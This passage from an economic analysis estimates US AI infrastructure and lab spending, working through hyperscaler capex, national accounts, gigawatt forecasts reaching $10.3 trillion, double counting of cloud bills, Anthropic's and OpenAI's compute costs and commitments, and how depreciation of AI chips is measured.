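The hyperscaler total also leaves out spending by AI developers that build their own infrastructure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing tied to that plan. The total covers the capex of five other companies, so it excludes any part of this investment that they don't buy themselves.

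#### Official statistics

Epoch AI's estimate counts computer investment as AI spending when it exceeds the trend implied by computers' share of GDP in 2015–2022. The estimate also includes data center construction, which the Census Bureau surveys every month, and the networking equipment that connects the servers.

The networking estimate is the least direct. The official series for communications equipment also covers telephone networks and offices, so Epoch AI works from the sales of Arista, a maker of network switches. Arista had 19% of the world market for data center Ethernet switches in the third quarter of 2025, which implies a market of about $36 billion a year. The American share, 70%, comes to about $25 billion, and Epoch AI adds Nvidia's sales of a rival type of switch.

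This method counts Hyperion's construction no matter who owns the campus, and it leaves out data centers abroad. The trend is its weak point, because some of the growth in computer spending may come from ordinary businesses replacing office machines, which would make the estimate too high. If companies are cutting other computer purchases to pay for AI, the estimate is too low.

Apricitas provides enough data for a rough version of Epoch AI's calculation. In early 2026, data center construction was running at more than $42 billion a year and computer investment, adjusted for prices, at more than $270 billion. The annual rate of computer investment had risen 77%, or about $117 billion, since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Adding construction and Epoch AI's $25 billion for Ethernet switches to that increase gives about $185 billion. This is cruder than Epoch AI's calculation, which uses nominal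 dollars and a trend instead of a single starting point.

Taking 70% of the hyperscalers' 2025 capex as the American share gives at least $280 billion, half as much again as the estimate from national accounts. Part of the gap is non-AI spending, which the national accounts estimate excludes by subtracting the trend, and land, which national accounts don't treat as investment. The official figures are probably too low. Apricitas warns that they have trouble capturing purchases of computer parts, and imports of computers and parts were running at nearly $400 billion a year, well above the recorded investment in computers.

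Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, assumed in *Financing the AI boom* that the equipment in a data center costs three times as much as its construction, rather than using the trend. Applying that ratio to the $42 billion gives a total of $168 billion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has a ratio closer to two, which would give about $132 billion. Either ratio can mislead in a boom, because construction spending comes a year or more before the servers are installed.

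Aldasoro and colleagues' figure of 1% of GDP in mid-2025 includes factories that make chips and other electronics. Data centers and their equipment accounted for only about half of it.

#### Chip makers' revenue

Nvidia sells most of the specialized chips in AI data centers, so its sales are a quick indicator of the market. Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race*, an investment memo from May 2026, gave analysts' consensus forecast for Nvidia's worldwide data center revenue as about $73 billion a quarter, or some $290 billion a year.

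If computing equipment makes up two-thirds of a data center's cost, sales of $73 billion imply at least $107 billion in data center spending that quarter. The true total would be higher because this estimate leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips and those of Nvidia's competitors. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest buyers spent about $133 billion on capex of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, so the two methods give similar results.

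Chip sales are useful for checking capex figures, but adding them to capex counts the same chips twice, because the hyperscalers' capex already includes what they pay for Nvidia's chips. The timing differs as well, because a chip that Nvidia sells in March may sit in a warehouse until a building has power.

### From gigawatts to $10.3 trillion

The largest estimates come from multiplying the cost of a gigawatt by the number of gigawatts developers plan to build. Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 draft applies this method to the whole United States through 2032.

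The estimate assumes a campus that draws 200 megawatts, of which about 167 megawatts remain for computing after cooling and other overhead. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus can hold about 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and the rest of the computing equipment brings the computing total to $5.6 billion. The building costs $2.2 billion and the power infrastructure $0.4 billion. The campus costs $8.2 billion in all, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

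His March draft reached the same $5.6 billion through a different calculation, which assumed that 70% of the campus would hold AI chips at $40 million per megawatt. Filling the whole campus at that price would have raised the cost to $53 billion per gigawatt, so the agreement between the drafts gives the figure less support than it appears to.

The capacity estimate comes from a model of announced projects. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that the model projects 182.8 gigawatts completed from 2025 through 2032, 117.2 gigawatts completed later, and 226.9 gigawatts never completed. Van Nieuwerburgh thus expects developers to abandon about 43% of the capacity in the model.

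Multiplying 183 gigawatts by $41 billion per gigawatt gives only $7.5 trillion. Two assumptions raise the total to $10.3 trillion. In the podcast interview, Van Nieuwerburgh said he starts from the 2025 cost and assumes it rises 4% a year. He also counts the money that developers will spend before 2033 on the 117 gigawatts they will finish afterward.

The March draft included neither adjustment. Its total of $8.2 trillion was an upper estimate of 200 gigawatts of new capacity multiplied by $41 billion per gigawatt. The steps from one total to the other are roughly as follows, assuming developers complete the same capacity every year.

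| Step | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| March draft, 200 gigawatts at $41 billion | 8.2 |
| 183 gigawatts instead of 200 | −0.7 |
| Costs rising 4% a year | +1.1 |
| Early spending on projects finished after 2032 | +1.7 |
| September draft | 10.3 |

The total rose by a quarter even though the capacity due by 2032 fell. If developers complete more of the capacity later, rising costs explain more of the increase and early spending less.

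Van Nieuwerburgh defends the rising cost by noting that he measures data centers in megawatts, not computing power. Better chips do more work per watt, but he expects the newest racks to keep getting more expensive and cheaper computing to increase demand for it. Multiplying new capacity by its cost also includes each gigawatt's chips only once, though operators may need to replace chips from 2025 before 2032.

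### How much of it has happened

Most of Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion total is a forecast. The five hyperscalers' worldwide capex for 2025 and 2026 should come to about $1.2 trillion. Even if all of that counted toward the total, about $9 trillion, or nearly nine-tenths, would remain for 2027 to 2032. That would average $1.5 trillion a year, almost twice what the five companies expect to spend worldwide in 2026. Including 2025 and 2026 spending by developers and joint ventures would reduce the remainder somewhat, while excluding the hyperscalers' foreign and non-AI capex would increase it.

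Other forecasters expect less capacity. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, predicted in *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) that installed American capacity would reach 118 gigawatts in 2030 and 194 gigawatts in 2035. Those figures include existing data centers, about 50 gigawatts by Van Nieuwerburgh's March count. If capacity rose steadily between 2030 and 2035, roughly 100 gigawatts would be added to the existing total by 2032. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the addition would cost about $4 trillion, just over half of the $7.5 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 gigawatts cost before he adds rising prices. BloombergNEF's second forecast, based on expected deliveries of AI chips, reaches 207 gigawatts by 2033, according to Utility Dive.

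Forecasts from 451 Research, which S&P Global owns, are closer to Van Nieuwerburgh's. According to S&P Global (2026), American data centers drew about 64 gigawatts from the grid in 2025 and will need about 183 gigawatts in 2030. That is growth of about 24 gigawatts a year, compared with about 23 in Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast. His figure of 183 gigawatts matches only by coincidence, because it counts additions rather than total demand.

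Forecasts have so far tended to be too low. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 figure by 52% in seven months and admitted that it had underestimated capacity in 2025. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues cited projections that annual data center spending in the United States would rise by between $100 billion and $225 billion over five years, from about 0.5% of GDP to at most around $375 billion. The four companies' October plans already imply more than $500 billion of spending in the United States in 2026, assuming a 70% American share, though some of that money is not for data centers.

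These misses make a large buildout more believable, but developers may still be unable to finish 183 gigawatts by 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh warned in a March draft that chip shortages could leave much of the planned capacity unbuilt, and that connecting a site to the grid can take several years. Tomales Bay Capital put the wait for large transformers at more than 160 weeks, so a developer who orders one at the end of 2026 may not receive it until 2030.

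## Cloud bills, research spending and training runs

AI labs develop AI models and sell the use of them. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, own few large data centers and rent most of their computing power, or compute, from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The providers buy servers, most of which contain Nvidia chips. The same computing power can therefore appear as a lab's expense, a provider's capital expenditure and a chip maker's revenue.

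### One dollar in several accounts

Suppose a lab raises $100 million from investors and spends all of it on a year of cloud computing. The provider spends $80 million on equipment, including $60 million on chips, and the other $20 million covers electricity, wages and profit.

| Record | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lab's cloud bill | 100 |
| Provider's capex | 80 |
| Chip maker's revenue | 60 |
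| Sum | 240 |

The sum is $240 million, although the lab had only $100 million to spend. It includes the chips three times, the other $20 million of equipment twice, and the provider's remaining $20 million once. Adding the funding round would bring the total to $340 million and count the chips a fourth time.

To avoid double counting, an analyst should count either the purchase of the assets or the payments for using them. In the example, purchases total $80 million, the amount of new AI infrastructure, and payments total $100 million, the cost of the lab's work.

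In practice, cloud bills and server purchases also fall in different years, because a provider buys a server once and rents it out for several years. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimated that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Major cloud providers quoted $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one. Four years of rent at those prices would total at least $26 million, so an analyst who added the rent to the installation cost would report a $4.5 million rack as more than $30 million of AI spending. Large customers negotiate lower prices, which would reduce the error but not remove it.

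Many real chains are longer than the one in the example. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, a rocket company that also runs AI data centers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips involved. Nvidia's sales, SpaceX's capex and rental income, and Anthropic's expenses will all include those chips. A landlord can add another link, as at Meta's Hyperion campus.

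Some of the money also circulates among the same companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power and buy its models. A dollar that Amazon invests can return to Amazon as cloud revenue and then pay for chips. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips, has also offered it up to $42 billion in financing, according to Forlini. Anthropic's revenue also overlaps with that of its cloud providers. When a customer buys its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the provider's share as a marketing cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains.

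Companies may also hold investors' money for years before spending it on computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A total that counts funding rounds as AI investment would include all $141 billion.

Counting payments misses computing costs at Google and Meta, which develop models in data centers they own and receive no cloud bill. The equivalent cost is the depreciation of the machines their researchers use, plus electricity and other running costs. Neither company publishes separate accounts for its AI research.

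### How a training run enters the accounts

A training run is the computation that produces a model. American accounting rules generally require companies to deduct research and development costs from profit in the year they occur. A lab that rents servers for a training run therefore records the bill as an expense rather than an asset, even if the model brings in revenue for years. If the lab owned the servers, it would record them as assets and each year's depreciation as a research expense.

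Government statisticians, by contrast, try to avoid counting the same value twice. GDP leaves out intermediate inputs, the things one business uses up in making something else, because the final product's price already includes their value. Examples from Carpinelli and colleagues show that the same cloud server can be counted in GDP or left out as an intermediate input.

| Event | Company accounts | US national accounts |
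|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider buys servers | Asset, part of capex | Investment in equipment |
| A lab rents servers to train a model | Research expense | Investment in intellectual property |
| A carmaker runs factory software in the cloud | Operating expense | Intermediate input |
| A household subscribes to ChatGPT | Revenue for OpenAI | Consumption |
| A foreign firm rents an American data center | Revenue for the provider | Export |

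According to Carpinelli and colleagues, a training run counts as investment only if the lab records the bill for it as research and development. If the lab charged the same bill to customer service, it would count as an intermediate input. Statisticians can also misclassify hardware by recording an AI server as something a business used up instead of a long-lived asset.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has counted research as investment in US GDP only since July 2013. Before then, it treated a company's research as an intermediate input, although it had counted software as investment since 1999. The 2013 change added about 2.5% to measured GDP for 2012. BEA also revised its figures back to 1929, so the Manhattan Project's and Apollo's shares of GDP, if calculated from current tables, already reflect the larger GDP. Federal research was already in GDP as government consumption, and BEA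 reclassified it as government investment.

In March 2025 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 System of National Accounts, the latest version of the manual that countries follow in compiling their national accounts. Most countries plan to apply it around 2029 or 2030. The manual classifies AI as a type of computer software and recommends showing it separately. It also treats data as a produced asset if a business uses them for more than a year, and values them mainly by what they cost to produce. Under these rules, a lab's spending on long-lived training data would count as investment, as its training runs already do. BEA could then publish a separate line for AI.

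National accounts count both the purchase of computers and the payments to rent them for research. Suppose a provider buys $100 million of servers that wear out over five years, and a lab rents them for research at cost, paying $20 million a year. Over the five years, statisticians record $100 million of investment in computers and $100 million in research, or $200 million in all. This is correct for gross investment, because the economy produced both the servers and the research. Subtracting the $100 million the servers lost in value leaves $100 million. Adding research to computers therefore overstates what AI cost unless that loss is subtracted. Epoch AI's estimate from national statistics avoids the problem by counting computers, networking and construction and leaving research out.

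### Research, serving customers and staff

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and added its third-quarter results on November 2. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The total for the first nine months of the year was $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025.

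Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the period imply total operating costs of about $34.5 billion, of which compute made up 55%. The other $15.7 billion covered staff, marketing and everything else, including roughly $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

The compute line in the filing combines research with running finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimated the 2025 split from figures reported by The Information, a technology news site. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training, which Epoch AI takes to mean all research compute, and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion of the $9.7 billion total went to staff and other costs.

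These figures came from the company's own projections near the end of the year, but they are consistent with its earlier spending growth. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put its compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and found that it had been quadrupling each year. Two years of growth at that rate gives $6.9 billion for 2025, close to Epoch AI's $6.8 billion.

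The 2025 division can't simply carry over to 2026. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, serving customers would have cost $19.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the company spent on all compute. The cost of serving customers per dollar of revenue must have fallen, but the filing's combined figure does not show by how much. Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should be able to track how labs allocate their compute, which would help fill this gap.

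The best breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending is from 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute that the company was spreading over several years. Epoch AI estimated training and research compute at about $5 billion in total, more than the $4 billion in the press reports, presumably because the $1 billion was only one year's portion of a larger bill. Epoch AI calls these numbers quite uncertain and says the meaning of the $1 billion isn't entirely clear.

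OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 reached the press without an official filing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 amount, which implies that OpenAI spent about $17 billion that year.

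| Lab and period | Research and training compute | Compute for customers | Staff and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5 | 1.8 | – | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 17, both uses | – | 17 | 34 |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | 18.8, both uses | – | 15.7 | 34.5 |

All amounts are in billions of dollars, and the figures for both uses include compute for customers. "Staff and other" is what remains after subtracting compute, so it is not a measure of salaries. Public records still do not separate staff costs for researchers from those for salespeople.

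The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of research spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs for models it released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, a tenth of its $5 billion research and training bill. The rest went to smaller experiments, basic research, and synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates. Epoch AI reports a similar pattern at other labs.

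Discussions of a leading model's cost often count only the final training run. Epoch AI notes that this figure may be close to what a competitor would pay once it knew which methods worked. It is a poor measure of the cost of finding those methods. Pricing a new model by its final run is like pricing the first Moon landing by the cost of the Apollo 11 flight, without the years of design and testing before it.

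### Commitments and spending

A commitment is a signed agreement to pay for something later. The published total for Anthropic's commitments changed repeatedly within eight weeks in 2026, while the company spent less than $10 billion a quarter on compute.

In early September, a newsletter post titled *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cited The Information's count of $517 billion for Anthropic's cloud bill. In October, Parekh reported that a draft of the share prospectus put the bill at up to $750 billion. Using the published version, Forlini put it at $542 billion to $567 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Mowshowitz's figure is probably higher because it includes the SpaceX deals and $125.2 billion of data center leases. Adding both to Forlini's range gives $788 billion to $813 billion. Anthropic's November amendment gave a single total of $895.4 billion.

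| Part of the $895.4 billion | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after September 2026 | 69.8 |
| Due before 2031, including those 12 months | 447.5 |
| Due later, nearly all between 2031 and 2045 | 447.9 |

The amount due before 2031 averages about $105 billion a year. Some of the total may never fall due, because about $213.8 billion of the agreements are still cancellable by Anthropic or depend on conditions that have not yet been met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Without those agreements, the total would be about $682 billion. The full $895 billion is not directly comparable to the $25.8 billion NASA spent on Apollo, because it covers commitments spanning up to two decades rather than money already spent.

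Adding up commitments can also count the same data centers twice. In the October draft, Anthropic owed about $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's. Bloomberg's $3 trillion total includes those companies' own commitments to build data centers and buy power. Anthropic's payments will help cover the cost of that capacity, so adding its $895 billion to the $3 trillion would count some of that cost twice.

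The same caution applies to OpenAI. In September, Parekh put its compute commitments at $750 billion, about fifteen times the $50 billion Epoch AI expects the company to spend on compute in 2026.

Money already spent is the better measure, but it can rise faster than the amount of computing a lab receives when the lab shifts to shorter contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute came under short-term agreements, which cost significantly more than comparable multi-year ones. This was about half of the quarter's compute bill.

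Anthropic's data center leases may also change how its spending is recorded. The company plans to lease dedicated sites from partners that supply the land, buildings and power, and Forlini reports five-year lease payments of $125.2 billion, excluding interest. If accountants classify these as finance leases, the leased equipment will appear as an asset on Anthropic's balance sheet, and the same kind of training that Anthropic now pays for through cloud bills would be recorded partly as depreciation. It would then be correct to add Anthropic's capex on this equipment to the hyperscalers' capex, as long as the partners' spending on it was not also counted.

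### What to compare with Apollo and the Manhattan Project

The usual totals for Apollo and the Manhattan Project are almost entirely development costs, as explained in the section on the state programs. The closest AI equivalent is what labs spend on developing models, including researchers' pay, experiments, failed attempts and final training runs. Spending on the whole AI buildout also covers deployment, as spending on the interstate highways did.

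The choice of measure changes the result by roughly a factor of ten. OpenAI and Anthropic together had costs of about $44 billion in 2025, including everything they spent on customers, while five hyperscalers had capital expenditure of more than $400 billion. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, for research and customers combined. OpenAI and the other leading developers together did not use most of that computing power.

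Research spending is still large by historical standards. Anthropic's total costs in 2026 will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter resembles the third, and OpenAI plans to spend another $50 billion on compute alone. Their combined $100 billion is close to the $122 billion a year that would match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP today. Part of the $100 billion pays for serving customers, so the two labs' development spending is lower. Research at Google, Meta and other developers would raise the total.

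Several labs probably run similar experiments, but adding their research budgets is not double counting, because each experiment uses its own chips and staff time. The Manhattan Project's total likewise includes the heavy water plants it built as a backup. The sum should exclude the chip makers' research, because the price of the chips already covers it.

One difficulty is that the Manhattan Project's accounts include the full cost of its plant, 73% of the total, although Oak Ridge went on enriching uranium for decades. A lab pays only for the time it uses a server. At the list prices in the Bank of Italy economists' example, however, a year's rent is already more than the $4.5 million cost of installing the rack, so rent at those prices does not understate the cost of AI development relative to the bomb project. It may overstate the resources involved, since it includes the provider's profit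 and the chip maker's. DuPont, by contrast, built and ran the Hanford plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

There is a serious argument for counting the whole buildout as development. The same chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that older chips often move to less demanding work. If no one can say which chips are for research, the line between development and deployment might be arbitrary, and the total would be the only firm number.

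This argument applies to capital expenditure, because any division of a data center's price depends on assumptions about how tenants will use the chips over the chips' remaining lives. It is much weaker for the labs' own spending, because cloud providers commonly bill by the hour for each chip, and a lab can record which job ran during that hour. Schwartz and his colleagues had no such records when they estimated the nuclear share of general military spending.

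Some costs are hard to assign when research and customers share chips. If a lab runs experiments on spare capacity at night, charging those hours at the average price assigns research some of the cost of chips bought for customers. Charging nothing would make the research look free, although the lab would need other chips for it if customer demand rose. Synthetic data generation is also hard to classify, because the chips do the same work as they do for a paying customer. Epoch AI counts it as research because the output goes into the next model.

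A comparison can include both development spending and data center buildout if it lists them separately. Adding them together would count the chips used in training runs twice. Development spending should include what labs pay for research staff and compute, or depreciation and running costs in place of compute bills when a company owns its machines. Buildout spending should include the purchase price of the data centers and everything in them.

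## Depreciation

A company pays for a data center once, but the servers inside lose most of their value within a few years. Capital expenditure counts the purchase but not the later loss in value, so two programs with the same spending can leave very different amounts of usable capital.

### Gross and net investment

Net investment is gross investment, which includes spending on replacements, minus depreciation. Useful life is the number of years over which accountants or statisticians spread an asset's cost. The simplest method, straight-line depreciation, charges the same amount every year. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which depreciates by $10,000 a year over a four-year life or $5,000 a year over eight.

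The capital stock is the value of all the capital in place. It changes from one year to the next as follows:

Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ + Iₜ − Dₜ

K is the stock at the start of a year, I is gross investment during the year, and D is depreciation. Amazon (2026) reported that its property and equipment, after depreciation, rose from $252.7 billion to $357.0 billion during 2025. Its net investment, including warehouses, was therefore roughly $104 billion.

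Gross investment measures the resources a program drew from the rest of the economy in a given year. Subtracting depreciation gives net investment, the amount the program added to the capital stock. Depreciation is also a first estimate of what the owner must spend to maintain that stock, though falling prices can make the estimate inaccurate.

### A campus and a highway

Van Nieuwerburgh's one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, about $28 billion of it for computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 25, the campus loses about $6 billion in value a year, or 15% of its cost. If the equipment lasts three years, it loses nearly $10 billion a year. A highway that costs the same and lasts 50 years loses about $0.8 billion a year, or 2%.

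The assumed life of the buildings affects annual depreciation much less than that of the equipment. Amazon depreciates its buildings over as many as 40 years, according to the filing data on edgar.tools, while Microsoft used 15 years until mid-2026. Extending the life of the campus's buildings from 15 to 40 years lowers annual depreciation by about $0.5 billion, while extending the life of its equipment from three to five years lowers it by $3.7 billion. Buildings can also become outdated, since each generation of chips draws more power per rack and needs stronger cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that older sites may be expensive to refit.

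Suppose a country spends $41 billion a year for ten years, $410 billion in all, and prices stay constant.

| What the country builds | Value left after ten years, billions of dollars | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Highways lasting 50 years | 365 | 89% |
| Campuses with five-year equipment | 157 | 38% |
| Campuses with three-year equipment | 129 | 32% |

If equipment is depreciated over five years, only servers bought in the last four years have any value left, and buildings and power systems make up nearly two-thirds of the campuses' remaining value.

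### Replacement after growth stops

A fast-growing company owns few machines old enough to replace. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, calculates that if a fleet of GPUs, the main type of AI chip, grows by 50% a year, 61% of the chips are two years old or younger. In a fleet that has stopped growing, the share is 33%.

Once growth stops, gross investment has to equal depreciation to keep the capital stock constant. At constant prices, the one-gigawatt campus needs about $6 billion a year in replacement investment. The 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects American developers to complete by 2032 would need about $1.1 trillion a year, which is more than the five hyperscalers expect to spend worldwide in 2026. If the equipment lasted three years, the 183 gigawatts would need $1.8 trillion a year. Highways that cost as much to build would need about $150 billion a year.

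Prices of computing hardware don't stay constant, however. If, for illustration, the price of a given amount of computing power fell by 30% a year, an owner could replace servers bought five years ago for $5.6 billion with equally powerful ones for about $0.9 billion. An owner who wanted to keep the whole gigawatt in use would still spend about $5.6 billion, because the price per gigawatt has not been falling, but would get about six times the computing power.

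The $1.1 trillion therefore assumes that owners fill every gigawatt with current equipment forever. They would have little reason to do that if customers wanted no more computing than before, though competition might give them one. Rajgopal borrows Warren Buffett's idea of maintenance spending, which is what a business must spend to hold its competitive position and its sales. A cloud company whose rivals offer newer chips may have to replace machines that still work, and the new chips can also require new power and cooling systems. Companies don't publish their maintenance spending, so outsiders can only estimate it.

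Carpinelli and colleagues expect replacement purchases to continue for a long time if the rise in demand for computing is permanent. They say foreign suppliers would receive a substantial share of the spending.

*The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports that Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. He argues that replacement already accounts for most of the hyperscalers' spending, with only about a third going to expansion.

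Literal replacement can't account for Brightman's two-thirds of 2026 spending. By Zeoli's figures, the four largest buyers spent about $230 billion in 2024 and $380 billion in 2025, and planned about $670 billion for 2026. Replacing everything they bought in 2024 at full price would take only about a third of the 2026 total. Brightman's figure is much closer to depreciation. If everything lasts three years, a third of each year's purchases depreciates in 2026, for a total of $427 billion, or 64% of that year's spending. But buildings last longer than that. If a third of the money went into buildings that last 25 years, depreciation would be about $300 billion, and more than half of the 2026 spending would be net investment even if chips last only three years.

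### Server lives in company accounts

Hyperscalers choose the useful lives in their own accounts, subject to audit, and most of them have lengthened the lives of their servers.

| Company | New server life | Previous life | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6 years | 4 years | July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | 4 years | January 2023 |
| Oracle | 5 years | 4 years | 2023 |
| Amazon | 6 years | 5 years | January 2024 |
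| Amazon, some servers | 5 years | 6 years | January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | 5 years | January 2025 |

Amazon depreciated its servers over three years until 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), so it doubled their assumed useful life in four years. In filings quoted by Hudson Labs, Microsoft said it extended its estimate because better software and technology let it run servers more efficiently.

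In January 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed useful life of its equipment, which it expected to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion (Meta, 2025). Amazon shortened the life of some servers and networking equipment because technology was developing faster, especially in AI, and the change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation. Both companies were buying similar chips. Amazon rents out computing power while Meta mostly runs its own services, but the size of the disagreement indicates how much judgment goes into estimating useful life.

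Changing the useful life of equipment changes reported profit but not spending. If the owner of the $41 billion campus spreads its equipment over six years instead of five, depreciation falls by about $0.9 billion a year, and pretax profit rises by the same amount. The owner still has $4.7 billion to charge in the sixth year, so the total cost is the same. The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025) quotes an accounting analyst who accepts that experience may justify a longer life and notes that the change also improves short-run profits.

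The useful life a company assigns to its buildings can change its reported capex by changing how it classifies leases. In July 2026, Microsoft extended the accounting life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, according to the trade publication CFO Dive (2026). A lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers at least three-quarters of the building's useful life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so it can become an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capex. techstock01 (2026), in *Microsoft*, attributes a fall in the company's expected 2026 capex, from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, to this reclassification and reports no change in its investment plans. Comparing Microsoft's capex guidance before and after July 2026 therefore understates its growth by up to $15 billion.

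### Burry's charge and the replies

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers of using long useful lives to inflate their profits. He argued that companies buying chips with a product cycle of two to three years should not lengthen the useful lives of their equipment. In a post quoted by the Albany Advertiser, he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". According to Rajgopal, Burry estimated that the largest companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

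The charge of fraud is hard to sustain because the companies publish the useful lives they assume and often the effect of changing them. Those lives could still be too long, and if they are, the error has grown since Burry wrote. Five hyperscalers were expected to spend $800 billion in 2026, and two-thirds of that, about $530 billion, is equipment. Depreciation on that equipment would be about $90 billion a year over six years, or about $180 billion a year over three. For the 2026 purchases alone, the difference would reach Burry's $176 billion in two years.

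Nvidia's chief financial officer responded that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still running at full utilization, according to Zeoli. Google's infrastructure chief said the same of its seven- and eight-year-old chips. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that CoreWeave, a cloud company specializing in renting out AI chips, defended its six-year useful life for chips by pointing to customers who had signed new contracts for older ones. In November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that software keeps older hardware productive for longer.

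Burry had already rejected this kind of evidence, arguing in a post reprinted by Webull that full bookings show that chips are in use, not that they create value. He is right about the distinction, since a chip can be in use all day at a tenth of its original rent. Settling the dispute requires looking at physical failure and rental prices separately.

### Failure rates and rents

Chips seldom break, but Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argued that heat, electrical stress and rapid improvement in new chips make their real lives much shorter than their accounting lives. Zeoli traces the claim that heavily used chips last one to three years to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. He cites records from Delta, an academic computing cluster, whose operators replaced only six of more than 1,000 chips. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for the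 newer H100s. The H100 rate is uncertain because it rests on two replacements in 146 days, and chips in today's denser racks may fail at different rates.

Cloud companies also keep chips longer than six years. Google shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after launch, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight years, both for reasons other than chip failure.

GPU rents fall much sooner. An hour on an H100 cost more than $8 in summer 2023 and $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026 as demand exceeded supply. The A100's rent fell about 18% a year, from $4.10 an hour in 2020 to between $1.02 and $1.58 in 2026. Power and space for an A100 cost only about $0.40 an hour, so a six-year-old one still earns money. In August 2026, CoreWeave rented some out until 2029.

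Zeoli estimated that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At $2.35 an hour, it would earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years. The share of its six-year earnings still to come can serve as a rough measure of its remaining value, and the table compares it with three straight-line depreciation schedules.

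| End of year | H100 earnings still to come | Six-year life | Five-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 83% | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 36% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 24% | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 12% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

A chip loses value faster at first than under any five- or six-year schedule, but it still has value after three years. If equipment lost value the way the H100 has, a company that bought the same amount every year would own equipment worth about 1.9 years of purchases. Straight-line depreciation gives 2.0 years of purchases with a five-year life, 2.5 with six and 1.0 with three. Five years is therefore a reasonable life for estimating the capital stock, even though individual chips don't lose value evenly.

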